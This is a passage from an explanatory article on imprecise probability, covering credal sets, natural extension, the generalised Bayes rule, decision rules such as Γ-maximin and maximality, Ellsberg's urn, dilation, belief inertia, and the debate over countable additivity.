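Desirable gambles can also express comparisons. Someone who thinks one event is at least twice as probable as another will trade two tickets on the less probable event for one ticket on the more probable event, perhaps plus a tiny bonus. Wheeler points out that no set of lower probabilities for events can express this judgement.

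### Credal sets and the envelope theorem

A person can also represent her opinion by a set of probability assignments. In De Cooman's example of his journey to Lugano, a listener gives no numbers but judges that De Cooman is no more likely to have flown than not, no more likely to have taken the train than to have flown, and no more likely to have driven than to have taken the train. The assignments that satisfy these judgements form a triangle. The table lists its corners and, for each corner, the prevision of the earlier gamble, which loses 3 if he flew, gains 2 if he drove and gains 5 if he took the train.

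| Plane | Train | Car | Prevision of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.33 |

A prevision is a weighted average, so its lowest and highest values over the triangle occur at corners. The listener should pay up to 0.25 for the gamble and sell it for about 1.33 or more. If she had settled on the probabilities in the middle row, as in the earlier example, her buying and selling prices would both have been 0.25.

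The triangle is a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability assignments: it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. Every coherent lower prevision comes from such a set. Given someone's buying prices L, let M(L) be the set of all de Finetti's previsions P for which P(X) ≥ L(X) for every gamble X she has priced. She avoids sure loss exactly when M(L) is not empty. By the *envelope theorem*, she is coherent exactly when, for every gamble she has priced,

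L(X) = min {P(X) : P is in M(L)}.

The members of M(L) need only be finitely additive, like de Finetti's previsions. A minimum over a set of such previsions obeys the three axioms. In particular, the minimum for X + Y is at least the sum of the minimums for X and Y, because the prevision that gives X + Y its lowest value may not give X or Y its lowest value.

The theorem also explains Jack's mistake. He will pay €5,000 for the main prize, which makes sense only if green is at least as probable as black. In that case the side prize is worth at most €5,000, so no prevision in his set supports refusing to sell it for less than €6,000.

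In Walley's theory, the prices alone determine the credal set, so the set need not be read as a list of candidates for one correct probability assignment, though Miranda notes that it can be. Walley uses a pair of coin tosses to show that different states of knowledge can lead to the same prices. Each toss has probability 1/2 of heads. One person knows that the second toss has been arranged either always to match the first or always to differ from it. Another person has no idea how the tosses are related. The first person has two candidate assignments, and the second has those two and every mixture of them, but the minimum and maximum expected values of any gamble are the same for both people.

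Giving prices only for events can lose information. In de Cooman's example, the listener's probability is between 1/3 and 1/2 for the plane, between 1/4 and 1/2 for the train, and between 0 and 1/3 for the car. These ranges allow 1/3 for the plane, 1/2 for the train and 1/6 for the car, which contradicts her judgement that he was at least as likely to fly as to take the train. On her original judgements, she should be willing to swap a train ticket for a plane ticket at no charge, or at least for any bonus, however small. Someone who knew only the ranges would want a payment of 1/6. Walley therefore has to treat gambles as basic, whereas de Finetti could derive every price from the prices of events.

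### Natural extension

*Natural extension* is the procedure for working out what a person's existing prices commit her to. The natural extension E(X) is the highest price μ for which, with some stakes that are not negative,

X − μ ≥ Σ λₖ(Xₖ − L(Xₖ)) in every outcome.

(If there is no highest such price, E(X) is the supremum.) The right-hand side is a package she already accepts, and buying X for μ is at least as good, so she should accept it too.

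De Cooman works this out for the union and the intersection of two events. Suppose the woman will pay up to €0.60 for a ticket on rain and up to €0.50 for one on strong wind, and any combination of the two events is possible.

A ticket on rain or strong wind (or both) never pays less than a rain ticket, so she should pay at least €0.60 for it. Her prices don't commit her to paying more, because strong wind might come only on wet days. In that case, if rain has probability 0.6 and strong wind 0.5, the probability of rain or strong wind is 0.6.

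For a ticket on both rain and wind, the earlier calculation of the lowest coherent price carries over, so she should pay at least €0.60 + €0.50 − €1 = €0.10. Again her prices commit her to no more, since every day might be wet or windy, and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would then overlap by only 0.1. In general,

E(A or B) = max {L(A), L(B)},
E(A and B) = max {0, L(A) + L(B) − 1}.

With more events or more complicated gambles, one can find the answer by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints.

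De Finetti's fundamental theorem of prevision also gives intervals, but he expected the woman to choose a number from each. Vicig and Seidenfeld point out that she must then choose for one event at a time, because each choice can narrow the next interval. With lower previsions she can adopt all the lower ends at once. In the weather example she would pay €0.10 for a ticket on both rain and wind and €0.60 for a ticket on either. These buying prices are coherent, although no single prevision in her set gives both values. The two tickets together pay the same as a rain ticket and a wind ticket, for which she will pay €1.10, while the two prices add up to only €0.70.

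Jack can use natural extension to correct his prices and to price new gambles. It leaves his buying prices unchanged and reduces his selling price for the side prize from €6,000 to €5,000. Miranda then offers him a new gamble that pays €2,000 for green, €3,000 for red and €4,000 for black. He should pay up to €2,800 for it, because at that price it is at least as good, whatever the colour, as a fifth of the side prize bought for €800. Natural extension does not help someone whose prices already lead to a sure loss, because the formula then gives an infinite price for every gamble, much as any statement follows from a contradiction in logic.

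### Updating

Walley keeps de Finetti's conditional bets, but with separate buying and selling prices. Someone who buys X for μ, with her money back unless B happens, has the gamble I_B(X − μ), where I_B is 1 if B happens and 0 if it does not. If L(B) is above zero, her conditional lower prevision L(X given B) is the unique μ for which

L(I_B(X − μ)) = 0.

This is the *generalised Bayes rule*. It gives the same answer as applying Bayes' rule to every member of the credal set and taking the lowest result. If her prices are precise, it reduces to Bayes' rule.

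Miranda applies the rule to a race between three horses, a, b and c. Their lower probabilities of winning are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.3. The lower probabilities for pairs are 0.4 for a or b, 0.6 for a or c, and 0.7 for b or c. It follows that a's upper probability is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and that b's is 0.4. A rumour now goes round that c has an injury and will not run, which Miranda treats as news that a or b will win. To find a's new lower probability, consider a ticket on a at price μ, with a refund if c wins. Its prevision is

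P(a) − μ(P(a) + P(b)).

This is lowest when P(a) is 0.1 and P(b) is 0.4, which makes it 0.1 − 0.5μ. Setting that to zero gives μ = 0.2, the lower probability of a. The same method gives b a lower probability of 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45, so a's upper probability is about 0.55.

The range for a has widened from 0.1–0.3 to 0.2–0.55, even though the bettor has learned something. New information can also make a precise probability imprecise, an effect called *dilation*. In another of Miranda's examples, a player draws a ball from an urn with one green ball and one red. Its colour decides which of two other urns she draws from next. Each of those holds two green balls, one red ball and two whose colours she does not know. Before she draws, the probability that her first ball is green is 1/2. Once she sees that the second ball is green, the probability that the first is green lies anywhere between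 1/3 and 2/3. If the second ball is red, the range is wider, from 1/4 to 3/4.

The generalised Bayes rule may not determine the conditional lower probability if L(B) is zero. In Walley's pair of coin tosses, the lower probability that the tosses match is zero, because the model allows that they are certain to differ. If someone then learns that they matched, any lower probability from 0 to 1/2 for two heads is coherent with her earlier prices. A common remedy, *regular extension*, discards the probability assignments that gave the observed event probability zero and conditions the rest, which gives exactly 1/2 here. Walley prefers to start from a full list of desirable gambles. The prices leave open whether some borderline gambles are desirable, but the list specifies this, and so also determines the conditional probabilities.

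### Choosing between incomparable options

Someone with precise probabilities can always rank her options by their expected value, though some may tie. Imprecise probabilities may not produce a ranking. A lecture course for a 2026 summer school, Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, has a medical example. Two treatments for a disease vary in effectiveness with the patient's blood group:

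| | A | B | AB | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

An expensive test on a sample of eight people finds three in group A, two in B, one in AB and two in O. If a doctor uses these frequencies as her probabilities for a new patient, the expected effectiveness is 0.45 for treatment 1 and 0.4625 for treatment 2, so she should choose treatment 2. A cheap test cannot distinguish A from B, so it shows only that five of the eight people are in A or B. Treatment 1 is better, by 0.4875 to 0.425, if all five are in B, and treatment 2 is better by the same margin if all five are in A.

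In Walley's theory, a person prefers an option with payoff X to one with payoff Y if she would pay something to exchange Y for X. This holds when L(X − Y) > 0, which means that X has the higher expected value under every member of her credal set. With the cheap test, the doctor prefers neither treatment. She is not indifferent either, since a small improvement to one treatment would not make her prefer it. The treatments are *incomparable*, and her probabilities alone give her no reason to choose one over the other.

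Walley's rule for choice, *maximality*, rejects an option only if the person prefers another available option. This often leaves several options, and researchers have proposed other rules. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares several of them. *Γ-maximin* selects the option with the largest minimum expected value over the credal set, and *Γ-maximax* selects the one with the largest maximum. *Interval dominance* rejects an option only if its maximum expected value is below another option's minimum. *E-admissibility*, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one member of the credal set.

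Wheeler gives an example in which the rules disagree. An event has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. A person can choose a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, a ticket that pays 1 if it does not, or a guaranteed payment of 0.4.

| Rule | Options it keeps |
|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | The sure 0.4 |
| Γ-maximax | Both tickets |
| E-admissibility | Both tickets |
| Maximality | All three |
| Interval dominance | All three |

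Γ-maximin selects the sure payment of 0.4, because each ticket could be worth as little as 0.3. E-admissibility excludes the sure payment, because whatever the event's probability, one of the tickets is worth at least 0.5. Maximality keeps it, because neither ticket is worth more than 0.4 under every probability in the range.

The disagreement over the sure payment disappears if the person may toss a fair coin to decide which ticket to take. The coin toss gives her an expected value of 0.5 whatever the event's probability, so all five rules reject the sure 0.4. More generally, De Cooman states that if a person can mix her options in this way, the maximal ones are exactly those that are best under some member of her credal set.

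## Whether a belief can lack a precise number

Walley's theory allows a person's buying price to be lower than her selling price, but does not settle whether it ever should be. De Finetti thought a gap between the prices meant only that she had not finished thinking, or that others had not finished questioning her. His opponents think that someone with little evidence can lack a single number however carefully she reflects.

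### Ignorance and known symmetry

A person might give heads a probability of 1/2 both for a coin that has been tested and for one that hasn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the difference using the philosopher James Joyce's distinction between the balance of evidence, which is how far it favours one side, and its weight, which is how much of it there is. The evidence about both coins is balanced, but only the evidence about the tested coin has any weight. With intervals, a person can show this difference by giving heads a probability of exactly 1/2 for the tested coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the untested one.

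A defender of single numbers can answer that the difference between the fair coin and the untested one shows in how far she would revise each 1/2 after seeing a toss. This is a good answer, but it gives her no reason to prefer a bet on the fair coin, as many people do, because both bets have the same expected value. Her revisions also depend on her prior for the untested coin's bias, and she has no more evidence for that prior than for the 1/2 itself.

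Sometimes it is unclear which number would be neutral. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, describes an urn of 100 marbles of undisclosed colours and asks how probable it is that a randomly drawn marble is black. Dividing probability equally between "black" and "not black" gives 1/2, while dividing it equally among the eleven basic colour words of English gives 1/11.

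### The cube factory

Quantities cause the same trouble. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres, and a customer knows nothing else about their sizes. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, takes this puzzle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen and asks how probable it is that the next cube will have a side of at most 1 metre. If equal ranges of length are equally probable, the answer is 1/2. But a cube has a side of at most 1 metre exactly when each face has an area of at most 1 square metre, and the areas go up to 4. If equal ranges of area are equally probable, the answer is 1/4. One can do the same with volume:

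| Quantity with a uniform distribution | Full range | Range for a side of at most 1 m | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0 to 2 m | 0 to 1 m | 1/2 |
| Face area | 0 to 4 m² | 0 to 1 m² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 m³ | 0 to 1 m³ | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same event, so no single distribution can be uniform over all three quantities. The philosopher Jon Williamson proposes choosing one quantity as basic, based on how the evidence presents the problem. That works if the factory advertises its cubes by side length, but other cases offer no such guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of climate models, which can describe the same process by how long ice stays in a cloud or by how fast it falls. The two quantities are inversely related, so a uniform distribution over one is not uniform over the other.

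A customer who keeps every possible distribution avoids the problem, because her probability that the side is at most 1 metre ranges from 0 to 1 whether she thinks about lengths, areas or volumes.

De Finetti can avoid the puzzle more easily because he never accepted the rule that equal ignorance requires equal probabilities. His customer can price the event at 0.3 if she thinks that is right, and coherence then requires the same price for the matching events about area and volume. The puzzle therefore counts mainly against the logical version of epistemic probability, in which the evidence has to determine the number. Statisticians still have no agreed way to get such a number. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, finds no consensus on which default priors, if any, are right. A personalist avoids contradiction but cannot point to anything that makes 0.3 a better answer than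 0.4.

### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg looked for cases in which reasonable people choose as if they had no single probability. In his best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person will draw one ball, and she has to choose first between options 1 and 2, and then between options 3 and 4. Vicig and Seidenfeld use these payoffs:

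| Option | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | €1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | €1,000 | 0 | €1,000 |
| 4 | 0 | €1,000 | €1,000 |

They report that audiences of very different sophistication most often choose options 1 and 4, the options with known chances of winning (1/3 and 2/3).

No probabilities fit both choices. Let r, b and y be her probabilities for red, black and yellow. Every option pays €1,000 or nothing, so however she values money, she should choose the option more likely to win. If she prefers option 1 to option 2, then r > b. If she prefers option 4 to option 3, then b + y > r + y, so b > r. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that nobody can describe such people as maximising expected utility "in terms of any probabilities whatever".

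An interval does fit these choices when combined with a decision rule. If black's probability can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the lowest expected values of the four options are about €333, €0, €333 and €667. Someone who follows Γ-maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value, will take option 1 over option 2 and option 4 over option 3. The interval alone leaves options 1 and 2 incomparable, because black may be more or less probable than red.

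Savage, whose axioms these choices violate, made choices of this kind himself when Ellsberg tested him, and stood by them. They may still be a mistake, as many common choices are. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two reasons for caution. Some experiments have found the pattern to be rarer than researchers usually assume. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet at unknown odds may have rigged it. If so, a person with precise probabilities could make the same choices out of suspicion. Suspicion may explain a quick answer in an experiment, but it is a less convincing explanation when someone accepts that the urn is honest and still wants options 1 and 4.

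### De Finetti's case for a single number

De Finetti did not deny that opinions are rough, but he thought people should calculate with exact values anyway, as physicists do. One reason he gave, in a 1931 essay that Vicig and Seidenfeld summarise, was that ranges soon become too wide to be useful when combined. Suppose the probability that a doctor will visit a patient is between 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability that he will cure the patient if he visits is between 0.25 and 0.40. The probability that he will visit and cure the patient is then between 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 and 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. De Finetti thought one could say nearly as much without numbers. But a single answer is no better than the numbers used to calculate it, and if those were guesses, the wide range reflects the uncertainty more accurately.

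De Finetti's main argument was that an interval describes what somebody has found out about an opinion, not the opinion itself. In their 1962 paper, he and Savage compared an opinion known only to within an interval to a triangle of which only the longest and shortest sides are known. If these are 6 cm and 5 cm, the area is 12 cm² when the third side is 5 cm and about 13.6 cm² when it is 6 cm. The triangle still has a definite area, which one more measurement would reveal.

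Comparing a belief to a triangle, which has an area before anyone measures it, takes for granted that a person already has a precise number in mind, and this is what the two sides dispute. De Finetti cannot easily insist that she has one, because he also held that a person's own probability cannot be unknown to her. If she has searched her mind and found only a range, that principle suggests that she has only a range. He could reply that she should try to resemble his idealised agent. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, objects that this is "the wrong regulative ideal", because even a person with unlimited powers of reflection would be claiming more than her evidence supports if she settled on one number.

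### Two hundred tickets

De Finetti and Savage also tried to show that using probability intervals loses a person money. A seller offers 100 tickets, priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100, that each pay €100 if an event A happens. He offers another 100 at the same prices that each pay €100 if A does not happen. A buyer may take any combination.

A buyer whose probability for A is 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A, for €2,016, and the 37 cheapest tickets against it, for €703. De Finetti and Savage assume that a buyer whose lower and upper probabilities for A are 0.53 and 0.73 buys only the 53 cheapest tickets on A and the 27 cheapest against it, for €1,809 in total.

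| Buyer | Cost | Gain if A happens | Gain if A does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.63 | €2,719 | €3,581 | €981 |
| Interval 0.53 to 0.73 | €1,809 | €3,491 | €891 |

The buyer with the single number gains €90 more whatever happens, because she has ten extra tickets on A and ten extra tickets against it, which together cost €910 and pay €1,000.

Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that de Finetti and Savage gave the other buyer the wrong decision rule by having her compare each ticket separately with buying nothing. This works for someone with a single probability, because the expected value of a package is then the sum of the expected values of its tickets. For someone with an interval, a package can be worth more than its parts. She might refuse a €54 ticket on A, which could be worth as little as €53 to her, and a €37 ticket against A, which could be worth as little as €27. But the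 two together cost €91 and are certain to pay €100, so she should buy both.

The reply succeeds. Walley's own rule, maximality, rules out the 80-ticket package because another package is certain to earn €90 more. A buyer with an interval may instead choose the same 100 tickets as the buyer with 0.63, or those that someone with 0.55 or 0.70 would choose. The seller's prices are also low enough that a buyer can profit without any opinion about A. The 50 cheapest tickets of each kind cost €2,550 and are certain to pay €5,000, a gain of €2,450.

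### Imprecise or indeterminate

The buyer with an interval may end up with a package that suits some single probability without having had that probability all along. Levi (1999) explains why in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*. He calls a person's probability *imprecise* if she is committed to one number but cannot say exactly which, and *indeterminate* if she declines to commit herself to one number, though she may know her own mind perfectly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes an earlier work in which Levi says that such a refusal may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not justify a number.

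The distinction affects what people may do. Levi imagines two bets, one that wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, and another that wins $55 if the hypothesis is false and loses $45 if it is true. If x is the probability of the hypothesis, the expected values of the bets in dollars are 100x − 45 and 55 − 100x. These add up to 10, so at least one bet has an expected value of $5 or more. Levi and de Finetti would therefore agree that a person who may take either bet or neither should take one.

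Now suppose that she is offered only the bet on the hypothesis and declines it. On another occasion she is offered only the bet against it and declines that too. With a single probability x, declining the first bet requires x to be at most 0.45, and declining the second requires x to be at least 0.55. No number satisfies both, so someone committed to a single probability has made a mistake, even if she does not know what that probability is. Someone whose probability is indeterminate has made no mistake, because for each choice some number in her range makes declining best.

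Vicig and Seidenfeld apply Levi's distinction to Ellsberg's urn. If a person's interval for the probability of black only reflects unfinished thinking, choosing option 1 over option 2 commits her to black being less probable than red. Yellow must then be more probable than red, so she should also choose option 3. The usual choices make sense only if her probabilities are indeterminate, so that choosing option 1 does not commit her to any number.

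Someone who uses this freedom to decline both of Levi's bets, one after the other, passes up a certain $10. Levi answers that if she expects both offers, she should consider them together and accept both. If she does not expect the second, he says, she has no reason to reproach herself. The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets in 2010 to argue that all probabilities should be precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he later acknowledged in an erratum that some decision rules for intervals forbid refusing both bets.

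Walley drew a related distinction between incompleteness and indeterminacy. A model of someone's beliefs is incomplete if it leaves out some of the bets she is disposed to accept. Suppose a questionnaire finds that a woman will pay €0.60 for a ticket on rain and sell one for €0.70, but more questions would have shown that she would pay up to €0.63 and sell for as little as €0.66. The original interval was that wide partly because the questionnaire was short. The gap between €0.63 and €0.66 is indeterminacy, because it remains however many questions one asks her. Walley thought that most models were incomplete in this way, so he could accept de Finetti's point about unfinished elicitation for much of a typical interval without accepting that the rest must shrink to a point.

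### Evidence that widens an interval

Dilation, in which new information makes a probability less precise, is harder to accept when the information seems to have no bearing on the question. The philosopher Roger White devised such a case. A man who knows whether a proposition X is true paints over the markings on a fair coin so that nobody else can tell heads from tails. He then writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. A woman who knows nothing about X watches him toss the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up.

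Before the toss, her probability for heads was 1/2. Let x be a probability for X. The coin shows both heads and "X" only if X is true and the coin lands heads, which has probability x/2. The probability that it shows "X" at all is x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2. So

P(heads given "X" facing up) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x.

Her range for x is 0 to 1, so her probability for heads now also ranges from 0 to 1. If the coin had shown "not X", the formula would have given 1 − x, which has the same range.

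White finds this absurd. The woman knew before the toss that her probability for heads would become the whole range from 0 to 1 whatever she saw, so it seems she should have adopted that range at the start. He appeals to van Fraassen's Reflection principle, under which people should match their present beliefs to those they expect to have later.

Defenders of intervals reply that the inscription is relevant to whether the coin landed heads. Once the coin has landed with "X" facing up, it shows heads exactly when X is true, so anyone who thinks X likely should now think heads likely. The inscription is irrelevant only if x, her probability for X, is exactly 1/2, and she has no grounds for that number. The two possible results also differ, even though they lead to the same interval, because heads means that X is true if "X" faces up and that X is false if "not X" does. Each single value of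 x also obeys Reflection, because the two possible later probabilities of heads, x and 1 − x, average to 1/2.

These replies explain why the interval widens, but they do not remove the practical problem. Suppose the woman uses Γ-maximin and can buy a ticket for €0.40 that pays €1 on heads. Before she sees the coin, she expects to gain €0.10, so she buys. After she sees it, the ticket might be worth nothing to her, so she refuses. By the standards she holds before looking, she does better to buy first, and if she could buy only later, she would prefer not to look. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that a person with precise probabilities never has to avoid free information in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports attempts to preserve part of Good's result for intervals.

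Dilation also makes the width of an interval an unreliable measure of how little someone knows. The woman's interval for heads had no width before the toss, because of the coin's symmetry, and the greatest possible width after she learned something. Conflicting evidence causes a similar problem. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a coin is biased toward heads or tails, a person may have a wide interval despite having plenty of evidence.

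### Evidence that leaves an interval unchanged

A completely open interval can also fail to narrow, which philosophers call *belief inertia*. Suppose that exactly one of two hypotheses is true, and that some evidence has probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. By Bayes' rule, a prior of q for the first becomes

0.9q / (0.1 + 0.8q).

A prior of 0.5 for the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and a prior of 0.1 rises to 0.5. Every prior strictly between 0 and 1 rises, but 0 stays at 0, 1 stays at 1, and every number in between is the posterior for some prior. Someone who starts with the whole range from 0 to 1 therefore ends with the whole range.

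Removing the most extreme priors does not solve the problem. Bradley describes a family of priors for a coin, each with a starting probability of heads γ and a number λ that measures how stubborn it is. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(γλ + h) / (λ + n).

The table shows what 500 heads in 1,000 tosses does to three priors that start at 0.9.

| Stubbornness λ | Before the tosses | After the tosses |
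|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.504 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.700 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 0.896 |

Starting from any one of these priors, one would eventually learn that the coin is fair. But if λ has no limit, some prior in the set will still give a probability close to 0.9 after any given number of tosses. Vallinder proves that the same happens if one keeps only starting probabilities in a narrower range, such as 0.1 to 0.9, since every value in that range remains possible after any finite number of tosses.

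Limiting the stubbornness does solve the problem. If λ can be at most 2 and γ anything between 0 and 1, the bounds on the probability of heads are h/(n + 2) and (h + 2)/(n + 2). They are 0 and 1 before any tosses, 1/3 and 1 after a single head, and about 0.499 and 0.501 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. A person can therefore begin with no view about the next toss and still learn quickly. She still needs some views about sequences of tosses, for instance that the order of the results does not matter. Bradley traces this solution to Walley, who accepted that a person completely ignorant about everything cannot learn, and called models of such ignorance "rather trivial".

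Joyce accepts inertia for the untested coin because someone who knows nothing about its bias also knows nothing about how tosses should change her mind. Vallinder objects that Joyce's view leads to inertia far beyond this case. Joyce wants people to keep every probability assignment that their evidence allows, and before any evidence comes in, that is nearly all of them. Someone who followed this advice strictly would learn almost nothing about anything. To avoid that, Joyce has to exclude some assignments without evidence against them, which is what she criticizes others for doing when they choose a single number. Martin starts from a range of 0 to 1 for every hypothesis but avoids the problem by not updating it by Bayes' rule. He relies instead on methods with guaranteed error rates over repeated samples.

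Vallinder's objection damages the claim that intervals are the only response that never goes beyond the evidence. It does much less damage to Walley's theory, which allows a person to add her own judgements. In Bradley's coin model, a person who uses an interval has to choose a limit on λ, and Bradley suggests that this choice reflects how much risk of error she will accept. A person who wants a single probability has to choose both λ and γ.

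## Finite and countable additivity

De Finetti's opponent may combine only finitely many bets, so he can enforce the addition rule only for finitely many events. This form of the rule is *finite additivity*. If no two of the events A₁, …, Aₙ can happen together, then

P(A₁ or … or Aₙ) = P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ).

*Countable additivity* applies the same rule to an endless sequence of such events:

P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

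Kolmogorov included an equivalent rule among his axioms in 1933, and nearly all probability theory since has followed him. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, quotes Kolmogorov's modest defence that the rule had been "found expedient in researches of the most diverse sort". De Finetti used countable additivity where he found it helpful but denied that coherence requires it.

### A ticket for every number

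A lottery has tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and exactly one will win. A person with no reason to favour any ticket wants to give them all the same probability. This probability cannot be positive. If it were 1/1000, for example, 1,001 tickets would have a total probability above 1. Each ticket must therefore have probability 0, although some ticket is certain to win. Finite additivity allows this, since any finite set of tickets also has probability 0. Countable additivity does not, because it requires the probabilities of all the tickets to add up to 1, and they add up to 0.

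A ticket with probability 0 can still win. In the standard theory, each point on a line segment also has probability 0 of being selected in a uniform random choice. Countable additivity permits this because no sequence contains every point on the segment.

Someone who obeys countable additivity has to favour some tickets over others. If she gives ticket n a probability of 1/2ⁿ, the first seven tickets have a total probability of 127/128, or more than 99%. Whatever probabilities she chooses, some finite set of tickets will have at least 99% of the total. De Finetti thought it strange that "a formal axiom, instead of being neutral" should force such a lopsided opinion on her. He accepted uniform distributions over finite lotteries and over intervals, and saw no reason to forbid one for this lottery.

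The uniform lottery is strange too because, as Howson points out, whatever number a person names, she is certain the winning number will be higher. Howson and Peter Urbach had earlier objected that nobody could run such a lottery, because any actual process would favour low numbers. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, answers that a degree of belief need not match the chance. A person can give the trick coin a probability of 1/2 for heads although she knows it is not fair. Likewise, she can give every number in a lottery the same probability although she knows the lottery favours some numbers, if she has no idea which.

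### Selling every ticket

The lottery exposes her to a sure loss if her opponent may make infinitely many bets. Her price for each ticket is €0, so he can take every ticket for free. One ticket wins, and she has to pay him €1.

Jon Williamson gave a general argument of this kind in 1999. Suppose the bettor's prices for the tickets add up to s. Finite additivity prevents s from exceeding 1. If s is less than 1, the opponent makes her sell him every ticket, so she receives s, pays out 1 and loses 1 − s whichever ticket wins. She avoids a sure loss only if s is 1, as countable additivity requires. Williamson allows any package of bets in which only a finite amount of money changes hands.

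De Finetti had already called arguments of this kind circular, and Howson defended that charge in a 2008 article and explained it again in 2024. De Finetti's own proofs also assume that a package of fair bets is itself fair, but he thought this was close enough to the truth for them, since they need at most three small bets. The assumption can fail for an infinite package. Someone who accepts the lottery values each ticket at €0 but the complete set at €1, because the set is certain to contain the winner. If we insist that the set is worth only the sum of the ticket values, we have already assumed countable additivity.

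The quadratic penalty, which de Finetti came to prefer to bets, does not condemn the lottery either. If she announces 0 for every ticket, her penalty is 1 whichever ticket wins. Suppose she announces d₁, d₂, … instead. If ticket n wins, her penalty is

1 − 2dₙ + (d₁² + d₂² + …).

To do better in every case, she would need every dₙ to be more than half the sum of the squares. But then infinitely many of her numbers would exceed the same positive amount, so their squares would add up to infinity.

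Infinite packages of bets can also hurt people who obey countable additivity. The philosopher Vann McGee devised an endless series of bets on tosses of a fair coin, and Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* uses the series to examine Williamson's kind of argument. The table shows a person's gains in pounds from the first four bets.

| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
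| Toss 1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | −1 | +12 | −12 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | −1 | 0 | +32 | −32 | −1 |

Each bet has an expected value of £1. For example, the expected value of bet 2 is 1/2 × (−4) + 1/4 × 12 = 1. But anyone who takes the whole series loses £1, even if tails never comes up, because she then loses bet 1 and the other bets are called off. Richard Pettigrew concluded in 2020 that a sure loss from infinitely many bets does not indicate irrationality.

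Lopez-Wild answers that McGee's series is a special case, because its running total can grow without limit. After n bets, a person may be ahead by (n + 1)2ⁿ − 1 pounds and then lose it all on the next bet. In the lottery, the running total never falls below −€1. Lopez-Wild takes a theorem from lecture notes by the statistician D. A. Freedman, who allows an infinite package of bets only if its running totals stay within a fixed bound. With that restriction, the opponent can inflict a sure loss on people who violate countable additivity but not on those who obey it.

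This answers McGee, but probably not de Finetti. Lopez-Wild explains McGee's series by pointing out that the expected value of the whole is not the limit of the expected values of its parts. By the lottery player's own probabilities, the same is true of selling all her tickets. Selling the first n tickets for nothing has an expected value of €0, however large n is, while selling them all has an expected value of −€1. She can therefore reject both McGee's series and the sale of all her tickets for the same reason. The dominated convergence theorem would guarantee that the expected value of a bounded package equals the limit, but the theorem depends on countable additivity.

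### Why stop at countable?

Williamson's argument also seems to prove too much. Easwaran observes in *Why Countable Additivity?* that it works even if the tickets can't be listed in a sequence. It would therefore forbid a uniform distribution over the points on a line, which almost nobody wants to give up. Critics conclude that it is arbitrary to require additivity for countable collections but not for larger ones.

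Easwaran defends it with an idea from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Suppose a person trades only at prices that are strictly better than fair. Her opponent must then pay something for every lottery ticket, but he can offer €1/3 for the first, €1/9 for the second, €1/27 for the third and so on. He pays €0.50 in all and collects €1. He cannot do this with a ticket for every point on a line, because uncountably many positive payments add up to infinity.

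Easwaran has another argument that does not involve betting. Suppose that in a second lottery, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the number of tosses is the winning number. Ticket n has probability 1/2ⁿ of winning this lottery and 0 of winning de Finetti's, so every ticket-holder would rather be in the coin lottery, although each lottery has exactly one winner. Easwaran's *Comparative Principle* rules this out by not allowing one probability function to give every member of a partition (a set of exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true) a higher probability than another function does. He shows that every violation of countable additivity leads to a violation of this principle. The principle allows uniform distributions on a line, since no distribution can give every point a positive probability.

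Bartha tries to reconcile Williamson and de Finetti. He agrees that prices must be countably additive and that the tickets may be equally likely, but he denies that a single ticket has a price. Any positive price is too high, and €0 is too low, because a free ticket might win. The person has only exchange rates between tickets. On Bartha's definition, her rate for B relative to A is k if she thinks it fair to receive k units if A happens in exchange for paying 1 unit if B happens. For any two tickets, k is 1. She has no such rate between a single ticket winning and the certainty that some ticket wins, so she has no probabilities for single tickets, and countable additivity is not violated.

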